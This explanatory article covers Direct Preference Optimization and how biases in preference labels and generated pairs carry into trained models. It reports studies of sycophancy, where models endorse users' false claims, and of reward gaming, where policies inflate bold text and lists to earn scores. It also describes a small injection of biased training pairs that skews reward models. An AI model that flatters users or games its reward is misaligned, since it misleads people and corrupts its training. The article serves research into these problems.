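# Biases inherited from preference data in Direct Preference Optimization, and its sensitivity to the reference policy and β

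## How Direct Preference Optimization learns from preference pairs

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each comparison consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which an annotator has marked as better. Training makes that response more probable relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the older procedure, developers first train a separate model to score responses and then train the language model to earn high scores.

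DPO learns which responses are better only from the preference labels. If annotators tend to favour long answers or a certain layout, the trained model can learn that preference along with the quality they meant to judge. How strongly it does so depends partly on the reference policy, a frozen model against which DPO measures changes in probability, and on β (beta), a positive coefficient.

DPO is normally a middle stage of training. Developers first train a model on a large body of text, then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example responses, then DPO, and often finish with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of training-data detection, lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three usual parts of a modern recipe. The open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 follow this order, and Olmo 3's DPO stage used about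 260,000 pairs, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). *Olmo 3* (2025) presents this stage as a way to raise capability beyond what SFT achieves, not just to match human taste. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a stage of the same type after SFT, and *Thomson* (2026) describes two before reinforcement learning, on the ground that preference data teach things like output format and the model's identity more efficiently.

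The most capable models rely less on DPO. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) lists recipes from 2026 that centre on reinforcement learning and distillation, in which one model learns to match the outputs of several specialist models. In *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course, Lambert calls DPO "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model".

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

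A preference dataset is a list of triples (x, y_w, y_l), where x is a prompt, y_w the chosen ("winning") response and y_l the rejected ("losing") one. One dataset in the original experiments, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection, has 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses and a label showing which one a person preferred. In most popular datasets, a strong language model now picks the winner instead, according to Lambert's textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Either way, the label is a single bit that records which response won, but not by how much or why.

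To learn from such labels one needs an assumption about how they arise. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring one response depends on the difference between two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

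The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Read in the other direction, the reward gap equals the log-odds of the preference, that is, log(p/(1−p)) for a preference probability p. (All logarithms here are natural.)

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the predictions. Preference labels therefore determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call this a known under-specification of such models, and they use it in their derivation.

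### Reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model

RLHF starts from a model that has gone through SFT. Developers sample pairs of responses from it, annotators label the pairs, and a second network learns to output one number for a prompt and a response. This second network is the reward model. It often begins as a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer on top, and its training minimises the average over all pairs of

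−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one.

After that the language model itself trains against the score. In this setting it goes by the name of policy, written π, and π(y|x) is the probability that it produces response y to prompt x: the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, the word fragments in which a language model writes. The policy should earn a high reward without moving far from where it started, so the objective has two parts:

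maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over responses generated by the policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy shifts probability onto responses that were rare under the reference. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that shift. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy could collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

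The usual algorithm for this step, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), takes a lot of memory and computation. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that it keeps four models in memory at once (the policy, the reference, the reward model and a value model that predicts future reward) and needs fresh responses from the policy at every training step.

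### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

DPO rests on the fact that this objective has an exact solution on paper. Take a single prompt and write the penalty inside the average. The policy then maximises the average of r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation, of the average of

log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) ] )

This would be a KL divergence if the expression in square brackets were a probability distribution. It is not one yet, because its values over all responses need not add up to 1. Dividing by their sum repairs that:

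Z(x) = sum over all responses y of π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between π and the normalised distribution, minus log Z(x). The second term does not involve π at all, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions coincide. The optimal policy for reward r is therefore

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy is the reference policy with its probabilities shifted toward higher-reward responses. A smaller β makes this shift larger. With β = 0.1, if one response's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, its odds against the other are multiplied by e², or about 7.4.

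This result was already known before 2023, but Z(x) made it hard to use. The sum runs over every possible response to the prompt, and nobody can compute it. Rafailov and colleagues got around the obstacle by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

and then putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. That model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both, and it cancels:

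P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log( π_r(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π_r(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) )

What remains contains only probabilities that two language models can supply. The final step puts the model in training, π_θ, in the place of π_r and asks for the parameters θ under which the observed labels are most likely. For one pair, the DPO loss is

L = −log σ( β · [ log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] )

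and training minimises its average over the dataset. The expression in square brackets is the margin: the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. The quantity β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) is the implicit reward of a response, so β times the margin is a difference of two implicit rewards.

The DPO loss is the loss for an explicit reward model with the implicit reward in place of the network's score. DPO therefore also fits a reward model, whose only parameters are those of the policy. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, as long as the reference policy gives every response some probability, every reward function corresponds to some policy, up to a constant for each prompt that cannot be determined from preferences. However, the derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution, and a real network trained for a limited time on a limited set of pairs may not reach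 the optimum.

### The gradient, with one pair in numbers

The gradient of the loss shows what a single pair does to the model. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, it is

−β · σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) · [ gradient of log π_θ(y_w|x) − gradient of log π_θ(y_l|x) ]

Moving the parameters against this gradient pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, with the same weight on each. That weight is β times the probability, under the current implicit reward, that the rejected response is the better one. It is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly and small when it favors the chosen response by a wide margin. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a model to raise and lower these probabilities without the varying weight, its summaries of Reddit posts degenerated into long repetitions of the word "when".

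Suppose β is 0.1, the default in the original paper, and that during training the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected response has a log-ratio of −3. The chosen response is then about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference policy, and the rejected response is about a twentieth as probable. The margin is 2 − (−3) = 5. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, a difference of 0.5. The model's probability for the observed label is σ(0.5), about 0.622, so the loss is −log 0.622, about 0.474. The gradient weight is 0.1 × σ(−0.5), about 0.038.

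| State of the pair (β = 0.1) | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training, policy equal to reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| The example | +2 | −3 | 5 | 0.474 | 0.038 |
| Both responses less probable than at the start | −1 | −6 | 5 | 0.474 | 0.038 |
| Wrong order | −3 | +2 | −5 | 0.974 | 0.062 |

At the start of training, every log-ratio is zero, so every pair has a margin of zero. When a pair's margin reaches 5, the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have risen by a factor of e⁵, or nearly 150, but with β = 0.1 the pair's gradient weight has dropped by only about a quarter. The pair therefore keeps pushing the policy in the same direction long after the policy has come to favour the chosen response heavily. β both scales the margin inside the loss and multiplies the gradient outside it,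 which is one reason its effect in training is harder to interpret than its role in the RLHF objective, where it sets the strength of the KL penalty.

In the row where both log-ratios are negative, the probability of the chosen response has fallen by almost two thirds, but the loss is the same as in the example. The loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster. Lambert shows this in a run with a one-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the margin widened while the log-probability of the chosen responses could still drift down. The gradient pushes the probability of the chosen response up, but all responses share the same parameters, so an update that makes one text less likely can also make a similar text less likely. The probability that both responses lose has to go to other responses, which may not be in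 the dataset.

### The assumption about the labels

The derivation is exact if its premises hold. The premise that matters most for inherited bias comes from the Bradley–Terry model. As Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) write in *BA-DPO*, both RLHF and DPO treat each human comparison as a "noisy but unbiased measurement of the quality gap" between two responses.

DPO models preferences with a logistic function, which allows for annotators sometimes picking the worse response, more often when the two are close in quality. These errors favor no particular kind of response, so over many labels they average out and leave the difference in quality. But more labels don't remove a bias that most annotators share, such as a slight preference for answers with headings. They only make the estimate of that preference more precise.

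An annotator who picks an answer because it is correct and one who picks the same answer because it looks tidy leave identical records, and the DPO loss counts both as evidence of quality. The loss has one reward for each response and no term for other reasons a person might choose it. The "reward" in the derivation therefore means whatever makes a response likely to win, and whether that is quality depends on the annotators.

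### Working without a separate reward model

An explicit reward model trained on the same labels rests on the same assumption and can pick up the same biases, but in RLHF developers can inspect it before the policy changes. They can give it a short and a long version of one answer, compare the scores, and correct or discard the reward model before it affects the language model. DPO has no such stage because the reward and the policy are one network and are learned together. Before training, developers can examine only the preference pairs and, if a model labelled them, that model. Lambert reports, for example, that a reward model scored the data beforehand for the similar preference stage of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. Developers can test such a scorer in advance, though its scores are not the reward that the policy ends up fitting.

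DPO also does not score new responses during training. A reward model can rate whatever the policy currently generates, whereas standard DPO uses a fixed set of pairs that may look less and less like the policy's own output. Early comparisons did not show a resulting disadvantage. In the 2023 experiments, on models of up to six billion parameters, GPT-4 acting as judge preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Later comparisons slightly favored reinforcement learning. Lambert summarizes several of them as placing DPO and its variants "a hair behind" it. He also holds that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the data and the starting model. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, cite DPO's much simpler implementation and more stable training as advantages.

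Anyone who has both the trained policy and the reference policy can still compute the implicit reward after DPO training. They sum the log-probabilities of a text's tokens under each model, subtract the reference policy's total from the trained policy's, and multiply by β. This works even for texts that neither model saw in training, and the original code returns these values when it computes the loss. The difference in implicit reward between two responses to the same prompt predicts which one would be preferred, but comparing scores across prompts is not meaningful because the derivation dropped the term β log Z(x). One can therefore measure how much implicit reward a finished DPO model gives to a longer or more heavily formatted version of an answer. RLHF would have allowed the same check on its reward model before the policy was trained.

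## Biases that human annotators and AI judges put into the labels

DPO treats every label as a noisy measurement of quality. Researchers have tested that assumption on real preference data by counting how often a response with some attribute beats a response without it. The most studied attributes are length, formatting and agreement with the user. Each helps predict the winner in at least some datasets, whether people or language models did the labelling.

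### Length and formatting in human labels

MultiPref, a dataset that Miranda and colleagues published in 2025, records who made each judgment, which most public preference datasets don't. Two crowd workers and two experts, from a pool of 227 people, judged each of its 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts. Ferrara and colleagues dropped the 26% of judgments in which the annotator called neither response better, then counted the wins for two attributes in the remaining 30,847.

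A response counts as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other response in its pair. About 59% of the judgments involve a pair with a long response, and the long response won 73% of them, a log-odds of 0.99. A response counts as formatted if it contains any Markdown, the markup that chat programs turn into headings, bold text and lists. Exactly one response was formatted in 26% of the judgments, and it won about 73% of them, a log-odds of 0.98.

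The result for length depends little on how "long" is defined. The log-odds are 0.91 (71%) if it means at least 1.25 times the words, and 1.05 (74%) if it means at least three times. But these are raw counts that don't control for other factors. A formatted answer that is also longer can add to both figures, and so can a long answer that won because it was right.

### Agreement with the user

Labels can also favour responses that tell users what they already believe. Sycophancy is when a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a false claim. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied its source in preference data in an early paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful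 or less assertive. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the human choice for 71.3% of unseen pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response won, though not always the top one. The effect was small, since no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthful responses also had an advantage.

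Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. For each pair of answers, five crowd workers chose between one that corrected the user with an explanation and a persuasive one that agreed. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves and had no internet access, so some of them may have failed to spot the error, which the labels don't distinguish from a preference for agreement.

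A more recent study found a weaker and less consistent preference for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how far responses from three human-labelled datasets validated the user's claim. Because agreeing is often correct, the model also judged whether the claim was valid. Chatbot Arena, the second dataset in the table, is a public website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. Community Alignment collects judgments from annotators in five countries. The gap is the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

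| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap, all claims (points) | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Excluding pairs whose responses agreed equally with the user, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The corresponding log-odds are roughly 0.35, 0.36 and 0.10, and even the larger values are little more than a third of the bias toward length in MultiPref. In Helpful and Harmless, most of the effect comes from cases where agreement was appropriate. Chatbot Arena is more worrying because its voters favoured agreement most when the user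 had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators have no general preference for flattery. They add that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement itself is rewarded.

The differences between datasets may come from who labels them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) separates two causes of a bias toward the user's stance. Annotators may think a good answer should side with the user, or they may share the user's mistaken belief and favour the answer that confirms it. The second cause should matter most when people label answers to their own prompts, and the paper conjectures that such labelling produces more sycophantic models. Chatbot Arena collects labels this way, and its result fits the conjecture. But the three datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions,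 so the comparison can't establish whether the labelling explains the differences.

### How an AI judge produces labels

*UltraFeedback* (2023) is a standard example of a corpus labelled by a language model. It contains about 64,000 prompts, each answered by four different language models. GPT-4 scored each response on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the average of these four scores is the response's overall score. The instruction-following scale runs from 1, for a response unrelated to the request, to 5, for one that meets the goal and every restriction. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with the higher-scoring one marked as chosen. A widely used version of the corpus contains 61,135 pairs.

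The instructions given to an AI judge can also introduce bias. From a catalogue of 3,602 values, Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 that might make a judge reward sycophancy, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They used reinforcement learning to train a three-billion-parameter model with scoring rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed a value. After 1,000 steps, the rubrics that emphasised a value had produced inappropriate agreement about three percentage points more often than those that suppressed it. Values chosen at random, by contrast, made the model more sycophantic in some cases and less in others. The experiment did not use DPO, but the same judge could also pick the winners in a preference dataset.

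### Bold text, lists and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed measurements of formatting. Zhang and colleagues first counted how often six patterns occurred in the preferred and rejected responses of three datasets. One contained votes by Chatbot Arena visitors. The other two, UltraFeedback and a set of comparisons from AlpacaEval, contained GPT-4's judgments. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. Then, in a controlled test, they removed each pattern from 200 responses that contained it and asked GPT-4 Turbo to choose between the original and the edited version.

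| Pattern | People, Chatbot Arena (preferred / rejected) | GPT-4, AlpacaEval | GPT-4, UltraFeedback | GPT-4 Turbo's choice of the version with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6% / 4.5% | 42.8% / 16.8% | 3.2% / 2.6% | 89.5% |
| Lists | 38.8% / 31.7% | 61.7% / 50.0% | 34.5% / 27.9% | 75.8% |
| Emojis | 0.7% / 0.6% | 2.0% / 1.4% | 1.1% / 1.0% | 86.8% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5% / 15.8% | 23.3% / 21.8% | 22.5% / 24.0% | 80.5% |
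| Links | 1.2% / 1.1% | 1.6% / 1.3% | 3.2% / 2.3% | 87.3% |
| Affirmative tone | 7.3% / 6.5% | 10.1% / 9.1% | 10.9% / 11.7% | 88.8% |
| Average length in words | 192 / 160 | 325 / 239 | 198 / 175 | not tested |

People and GPT-4 both favoured longer answers, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, and Zhang and colleagues describe GPT-4's preferences as typically stronger. They find that GPT-4, unlike people, also favours emojis and links. The columns of paired percentages need some caution, since better models may both write better answers and use more bold text. The last column avoids this problem because the two versions have the same content, but it covers only AI judges. For people, the study has only the paired percentages.

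UltraFeedback shows weaker biases than AlpacaEval, even though GPT-4 labelled both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scoring each quality separately and then averaging the scores keeps the judge focused on content. This may partly explain the difference, but GPT-4 can still favour lists when it scores helpfulness, and lists are more common in UltraFeedback's preferred responses than in its rejected ones.

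Zhang and colleagues also used the controlled pairs to test five reward and preference models and the implicit reward of Zephyr, a model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. The five models favoured bold text in 78% to 99% of pairs. Zephyr's implicit reward favoured bold text in only 37.5% and lists in 50%, but exclamation marks in 72% and links in 58%. Zhang and colleagues call this consistent with Zephyr's training data. That is true for links but not for exclamation marks, which are slightly rarer in the responses that UltraFeedback marks as preferred. Counts of an attribute in the data therefore seem to predict only roughly what a DPO model learns from that data.

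The study's best-known result is about how few biased labels it takes to bias a reward model. The researchers started with about 72,000 UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differed by more than one point and deleted every sample that contained the pattern under study. They then added a small number of artificial pairs in which the two responses were identical except that only the chosen one had the pattern. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on each mixture and repeated the controlled test.

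| Artificial pairs added | Reward model's choice of bold text | Reward model's choice of lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

At most about 100 pairs, or 0.14% of the data, were enough to raise the win rate of lists from about 50% to 71.5%. The set-up favoured the attack because the added pairs differed only in the pattern, so nothing else could explain the labels, and the cleaned data contained no pairs in which an answer with a list lost. In ordinary data, where some answers with lists lose to better answers without them, a similar number of biased labels would presumably have less effect.

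*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) looks for the same kind of amplification in preference models that nobody deliberately attacked. It measures how strongly the presence of a feature correlates with human labels and with a preference model's choices. If the correlation is modest in the training labels but high in the model's choices, the model may have amplified a subtle artefact of the data into a much stronger preference.

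Zhang and colleagues then used their reward models as AI judges for DPO. Llama 3 8B Instruct generated five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst answer to each prompt with β = 0.1. Every resulting model used more bold text and more lists than the original, and the reward model's bias affected which pattern grew most. Even the reward model trained without any artificial pairs had this effect, so deleting examples of a format from its training data had not made it neutral toward that format.

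A second set of runs compared ordinary DPO with methods that keep generating and labelling new answers during training. These runs used a reward model trained with 0.7% bold-text pairs and 1.4% list pairs, together more than twice the "less than 1%" in the study's headline claim. In each of three rounds of iterative DPO, the model answered 20,000 prompts, trained on the ranked answers and became the new reference policy. After one round it was already about as biased as a model trained once on all 60,000 prompts, and after three it used bold text and lists far more than that model. PPO, the usual algorithm in RLHF, also produced a stronger bias than ordinary DPO. Adding a list is easier than giving a better answer, and a policy that keeps producing new answers can find and repeat whatever earns a high score.

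### When length and formatting are quality

Calling these leanings biases assumes that the preferred attribute has no value of its own, which is often false for length and formatting. Numbered steps explain how to set up a router better than a dense paragraph does, and a longer answer may include a warning that a shorter one leaves out. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that length has no natural target because a longer answer is sometimes better, and that the 0.99 figure counts every win of the longer response as bias. When they fitted a length preference together with the policy's implicit reward, so that other differences between the responses could account for some of the wins, the estimated length preference was between 0.69 and 0.81. But this split between length and other differences depends on training choices, because a shared bias cannot be distinguished from quality using the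 labels alone.

The controlled pairs of Zhang and colleagues show that GPT-4 prefers bold text when the words stay the same, but not that this preference is entirely a bias. Human readers might also find the bold version easier to use, which would make the preference partly reasonable. Its strength is harder to justify, because bold text won 89.5% of the time across varied prompts, and the researchers found cases in which formatting led GPT-4 to choose the answer with worse content. Nobody can run the same test for length, since shortening an answer changes its content.

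Zhang and colleagues also argue that even a genuine human preference for formatting can cause problems in training. Annotators who like an occasional list don't necessarily want one in every reply, but a model can increase its reward more easily by adding lists than by improving its content. By contrast, hardly anyone would defend some attributes as quality, such as a first name in the signature that suggests the writer's gender.

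### Shared bias and disagreement

Annotators can also differ in what they like, but only the leanings they share can reach the policy, because it is trained without information about who gave each label. Ferrara and colleagues write each annotator's leaning toward an attribute as a shared bias plus an individual deviation. Suppose every annotator favours answers with headings at a log-odds of 1. Headings then win about 73% of otherwise equal pairs, and a single reward fitted to these labels gives headings one extra point. If instead half the annotators lean toward headings by 1 and half lean against them by 1, headings win 50% of the pairs and the fitted reward gives them no extra points, even though both groups have a clear preference.

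Partial disagreement among annotators weakens a bias in the labels but doesn't remove it. Ferrara and colleagues built a test corpus with 60 simulated annotators, two thirds of whom favoured one group of names in the signature while the rest leaned the other way. The average leaning was 1.13 in log-odds, equivalent to a win rate of about 0.76, but the favoured side won at a rate of only 0.70 on pairs that differed only in the name, because some of the opposing votes cancelled out.

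When groups of annotators want different things, training favors the larger group by more than its share of the labels. Suppose that 70% of annotators always prefer a formal answer and 30% always prefer a casual one. If each labels the same number of pairs, the fitted reward gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. At the optimum of the RLHF objective with β = 0.1, this gap multiplies the policy's odds of answering formally by e^8.5, or nearly 5,000. A model that started with no preference would then almost never answer casually, although 30% of the annotators wanted it to. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, but it moves the policy toward it. Each judgment counts equally, so an annotator who labels ten times as many pairs as another has ten times the influence.

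Liu and colleagues list this neglect of minority views among the weaknesses of standard DPO and describe several methods that address it. EM-DPO estimates which types of preference exist among the annotators and learns a policy for each, while another method minimises the loss for the worst-served group. These methods depend on disagreement between groups, so they do little to correct a bias that every group shares, such as a preference for long answers.

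Dataset makers often check whether annotators agree with one another and distrust those who don't, but this does not help against a bias that the annotators share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that annotators work under common conditions, which can push their judgments in the same direction. Agreement then rises along with the bias. A single AI judge is an extreme case. GPT-4 alone scored UltraFeedback, so any consistent bias in its scores affected the entire corpus, with no other annotator to offset it.

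### Who the annotators are

Because the most common preferences win, it matters who the annotators are. The best public data on this come from PRISM, a dataset that links judgments to the people who made them. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which builds on it, PRISM's 1,500 participants from 75 countries described their background and values in a survey. They then wrote prompts, rated the answers of up to four language models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. The participants included a sample of 300 people from each of the US and the UK, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that its sample is larger and more diverse than those of some earlier human-feedback studies that give demographic information.

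Groups of PRISM participants differ in what they prefer. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) introduces a method in which a language model condenses a set of preference labels into a few written principles and then uses them to predict labels. Principles drawn from one group of PRISM annotators predicted that group's choices better than a standard AI judge did, but they did not transfer well to another group. This is thin evidence on how large such differences usually are, because the test used 30 pairs from one group and 80 from the other, and the researchers chose these groups because their tastes in models were known to be unusual.

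Two researchers tested whether a model trained with DPO absorbs such differences even from uncontroversial conversations. They used PRISM data from the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico, left out every conversation that participants had been asked to hold about values or controversial topics, and built about 600 preference pairs per country from the rest. They then trained four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, using DPO at β = 0.1, one for each country. If models pick up national attitudes from everyday preferences, each one should answer opinion surveys more like people from the country whose data it was trained on.

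None of the four models reliably matched opinion in the country its training data came from better than opinion in the other countries. The researchers compared each model's answers to 2,556 questions from international surveys with those of people in each country, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The US and UK models scored 0.02 higher on their own country than on the others, the Mexican model scored 0.02 lower and the Chilean model 0.03 lower, but all four confidence intervals included zero. Every model resembled American and British opinion more closely than Chilean or Mexican opinion, which suggests that the original model's leanings outweighed anything DPO added.

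The experiment did find slight differences in style. On 30 neutral prompts, the US model used more colons and a somewhat more varied vocabulary, and the UK model used more question marks. These were the only reliable differences among the 22 features tested, and about one such result would be expected by chance. A classifier using these features correctly identified which model had written a text 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

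The null result on opinions is only weak evidence that such transfer never happens. The model was tiny, 600 pairs is far fewer than a normal DPO run uses, and the informal write-up describes the work as exploratory. The Chilean and Mexican models were also tested on fewer questions than the other two.

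## Biases that come from how the response pairs are generated

Preference data can carry a bias even when no person or AI judge has compared the responses. Some datasets label the responses in each pair as chosen or rejected according to which model wrote them. Any consistent difference between the two models' responses then also distinguishes chosen from rejected responses, whether or not it makes an answer better.

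### Labels from model size

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposed a simple recipe of this kind, in which a larger model writes every chosen response and a smaller model from the same family writes every rejected one. Nobody checks the individual pairs. The larger model is better on average, and the hypothesis is that DPO can learn from this difference in quality, the "delta", even if the model being trained could have written a better response than either.

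Tülu 3's developers built its preference data by having strong models write the responses and GPT-4o pick the winners. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one. DPO on these new pairs raised the average score of Tülu 3's 8B SFT model on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for DPO on the original data. When GPT-4o relabelled the new pairs, it preferred the 3B model's response 80.5% of the time.

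Another experiment by Geng and colleagues shows why the recipe can also pass on a bias. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold sections when asked to include some. After DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three bold sections and the rejected one had two, it wrote 81.1 per answer, turning nearly every word into a heading. SFT on the same three-section responses lowered the average from 5.9 to 4.4, because SFT imitates the examples. DPO followed the direction of the difference between two sections and three, far beyond the number in any training example. DPO with the labels reversed lowered the average to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with three sections in both responses left it almost unchanged, at 6.1.

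The researchers chose the difference in that test, but in ordinary data two models differ in many ways at once, some of them unwelcome. After training on the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, the Tülu model's average score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model into unsafe answers) fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suspect this happened because Qwen 3B is itself easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so the pairs favored responses from the less resistant model. Their other results support this only partly. Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B, yet pairs from them also lowered the score, to 82.0, and the original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1. The prompts, which all these datasets share, may explain some of the loss.

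### How well one feature predicts the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how much a fixed pair of generators reveals about the labels. Take any feature f that a response either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list. Let p_c be the rate at which the generator of the chosen responses shows f, and p_r the rate for the generator of the rejected ones. A classifier that sees only f guesses that the response with f is the chosen one, and flips a coin if both or neither have it. If it may also bet on the absence of f when that works better, its accuracy is

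accuracy = 1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

Suppose the larger model uses lists in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. Only the chosen response has a list in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs, and the classifier gets all of these right. Both responses have a list in 24% of pairs and neither does in 14%. The classifier guesses at random on this 38% and gets half right, which adds 19%. Its accuracy is 75%, matching the formula's 1/2 + 0.5/2, even though it has learned nothing about which answer is correct.

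The proof assumes that the two models' responses are independent, but the result holds without this assumption. The accuracy depends only on how often just the chosen response has f minus how often just the rejected response has it, and this difference always equals p_c − p_r. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change the difference.

A gap between the two models that looks harmless across the whole dataset can hide larger gaps on particular kinds of prompt. Suppose half the prompts are maths problems and half are coding tasks. On maths, the larger model uses lists 80% of the time and the smaller one 30%. On coding, the rates are reversed. Each model then uses lists in 55% of its answers overall, and the formula gives 50%, no better than guessing. But a language model can tell maths problems from coding tasks, so it can learn that lists win on maths and lose on coding,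 and pick the preferred response 75% of the time on each. An audit that computes only one average per feature would miss this.

Drawing the responses from many models should weaken such shortcuts. If one pair of generators has a gap of +0.5 for lists and another has −0.4, an equal mixture has an average gap of 0.05, and a list predicts the label only 52.5% of the time. Curci and colleagues show that the average gap disappears if the winner depends only on qualities the developers want and the feature is unrelated to those qualities. Neither condition is safe to assume, because AI judges have biases and stronger models may write longer answers. The caution about domains applies here too, because the generators have to vary within each type of prompt.

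### Single pairs compared with many models

Curci and colleagues measured how much less a model improves when all the responses in its DPO dataset come from only two models. They started with the DPO dataset for OLMo2-1B-SFT, an open model with one billion parameters, in which an AI judge had ranked responses from many models. Keeping the prompts, they built five new datasets, each with responses from a different pair of models, and always marked the larger model's response as chosen. They trained with a form of the DPO loss that divides each log-ratio by the response's length. The original data raised the model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by an average of 0.14.

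| Source of the responses (chosen over rejected) | Chosen response is longer | Median difference in characters | Average change for OLMo2-1B-SFT, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, many models and a judge | 55% | 64 | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 | +0.46 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | 524 | +0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 | −0.88 |
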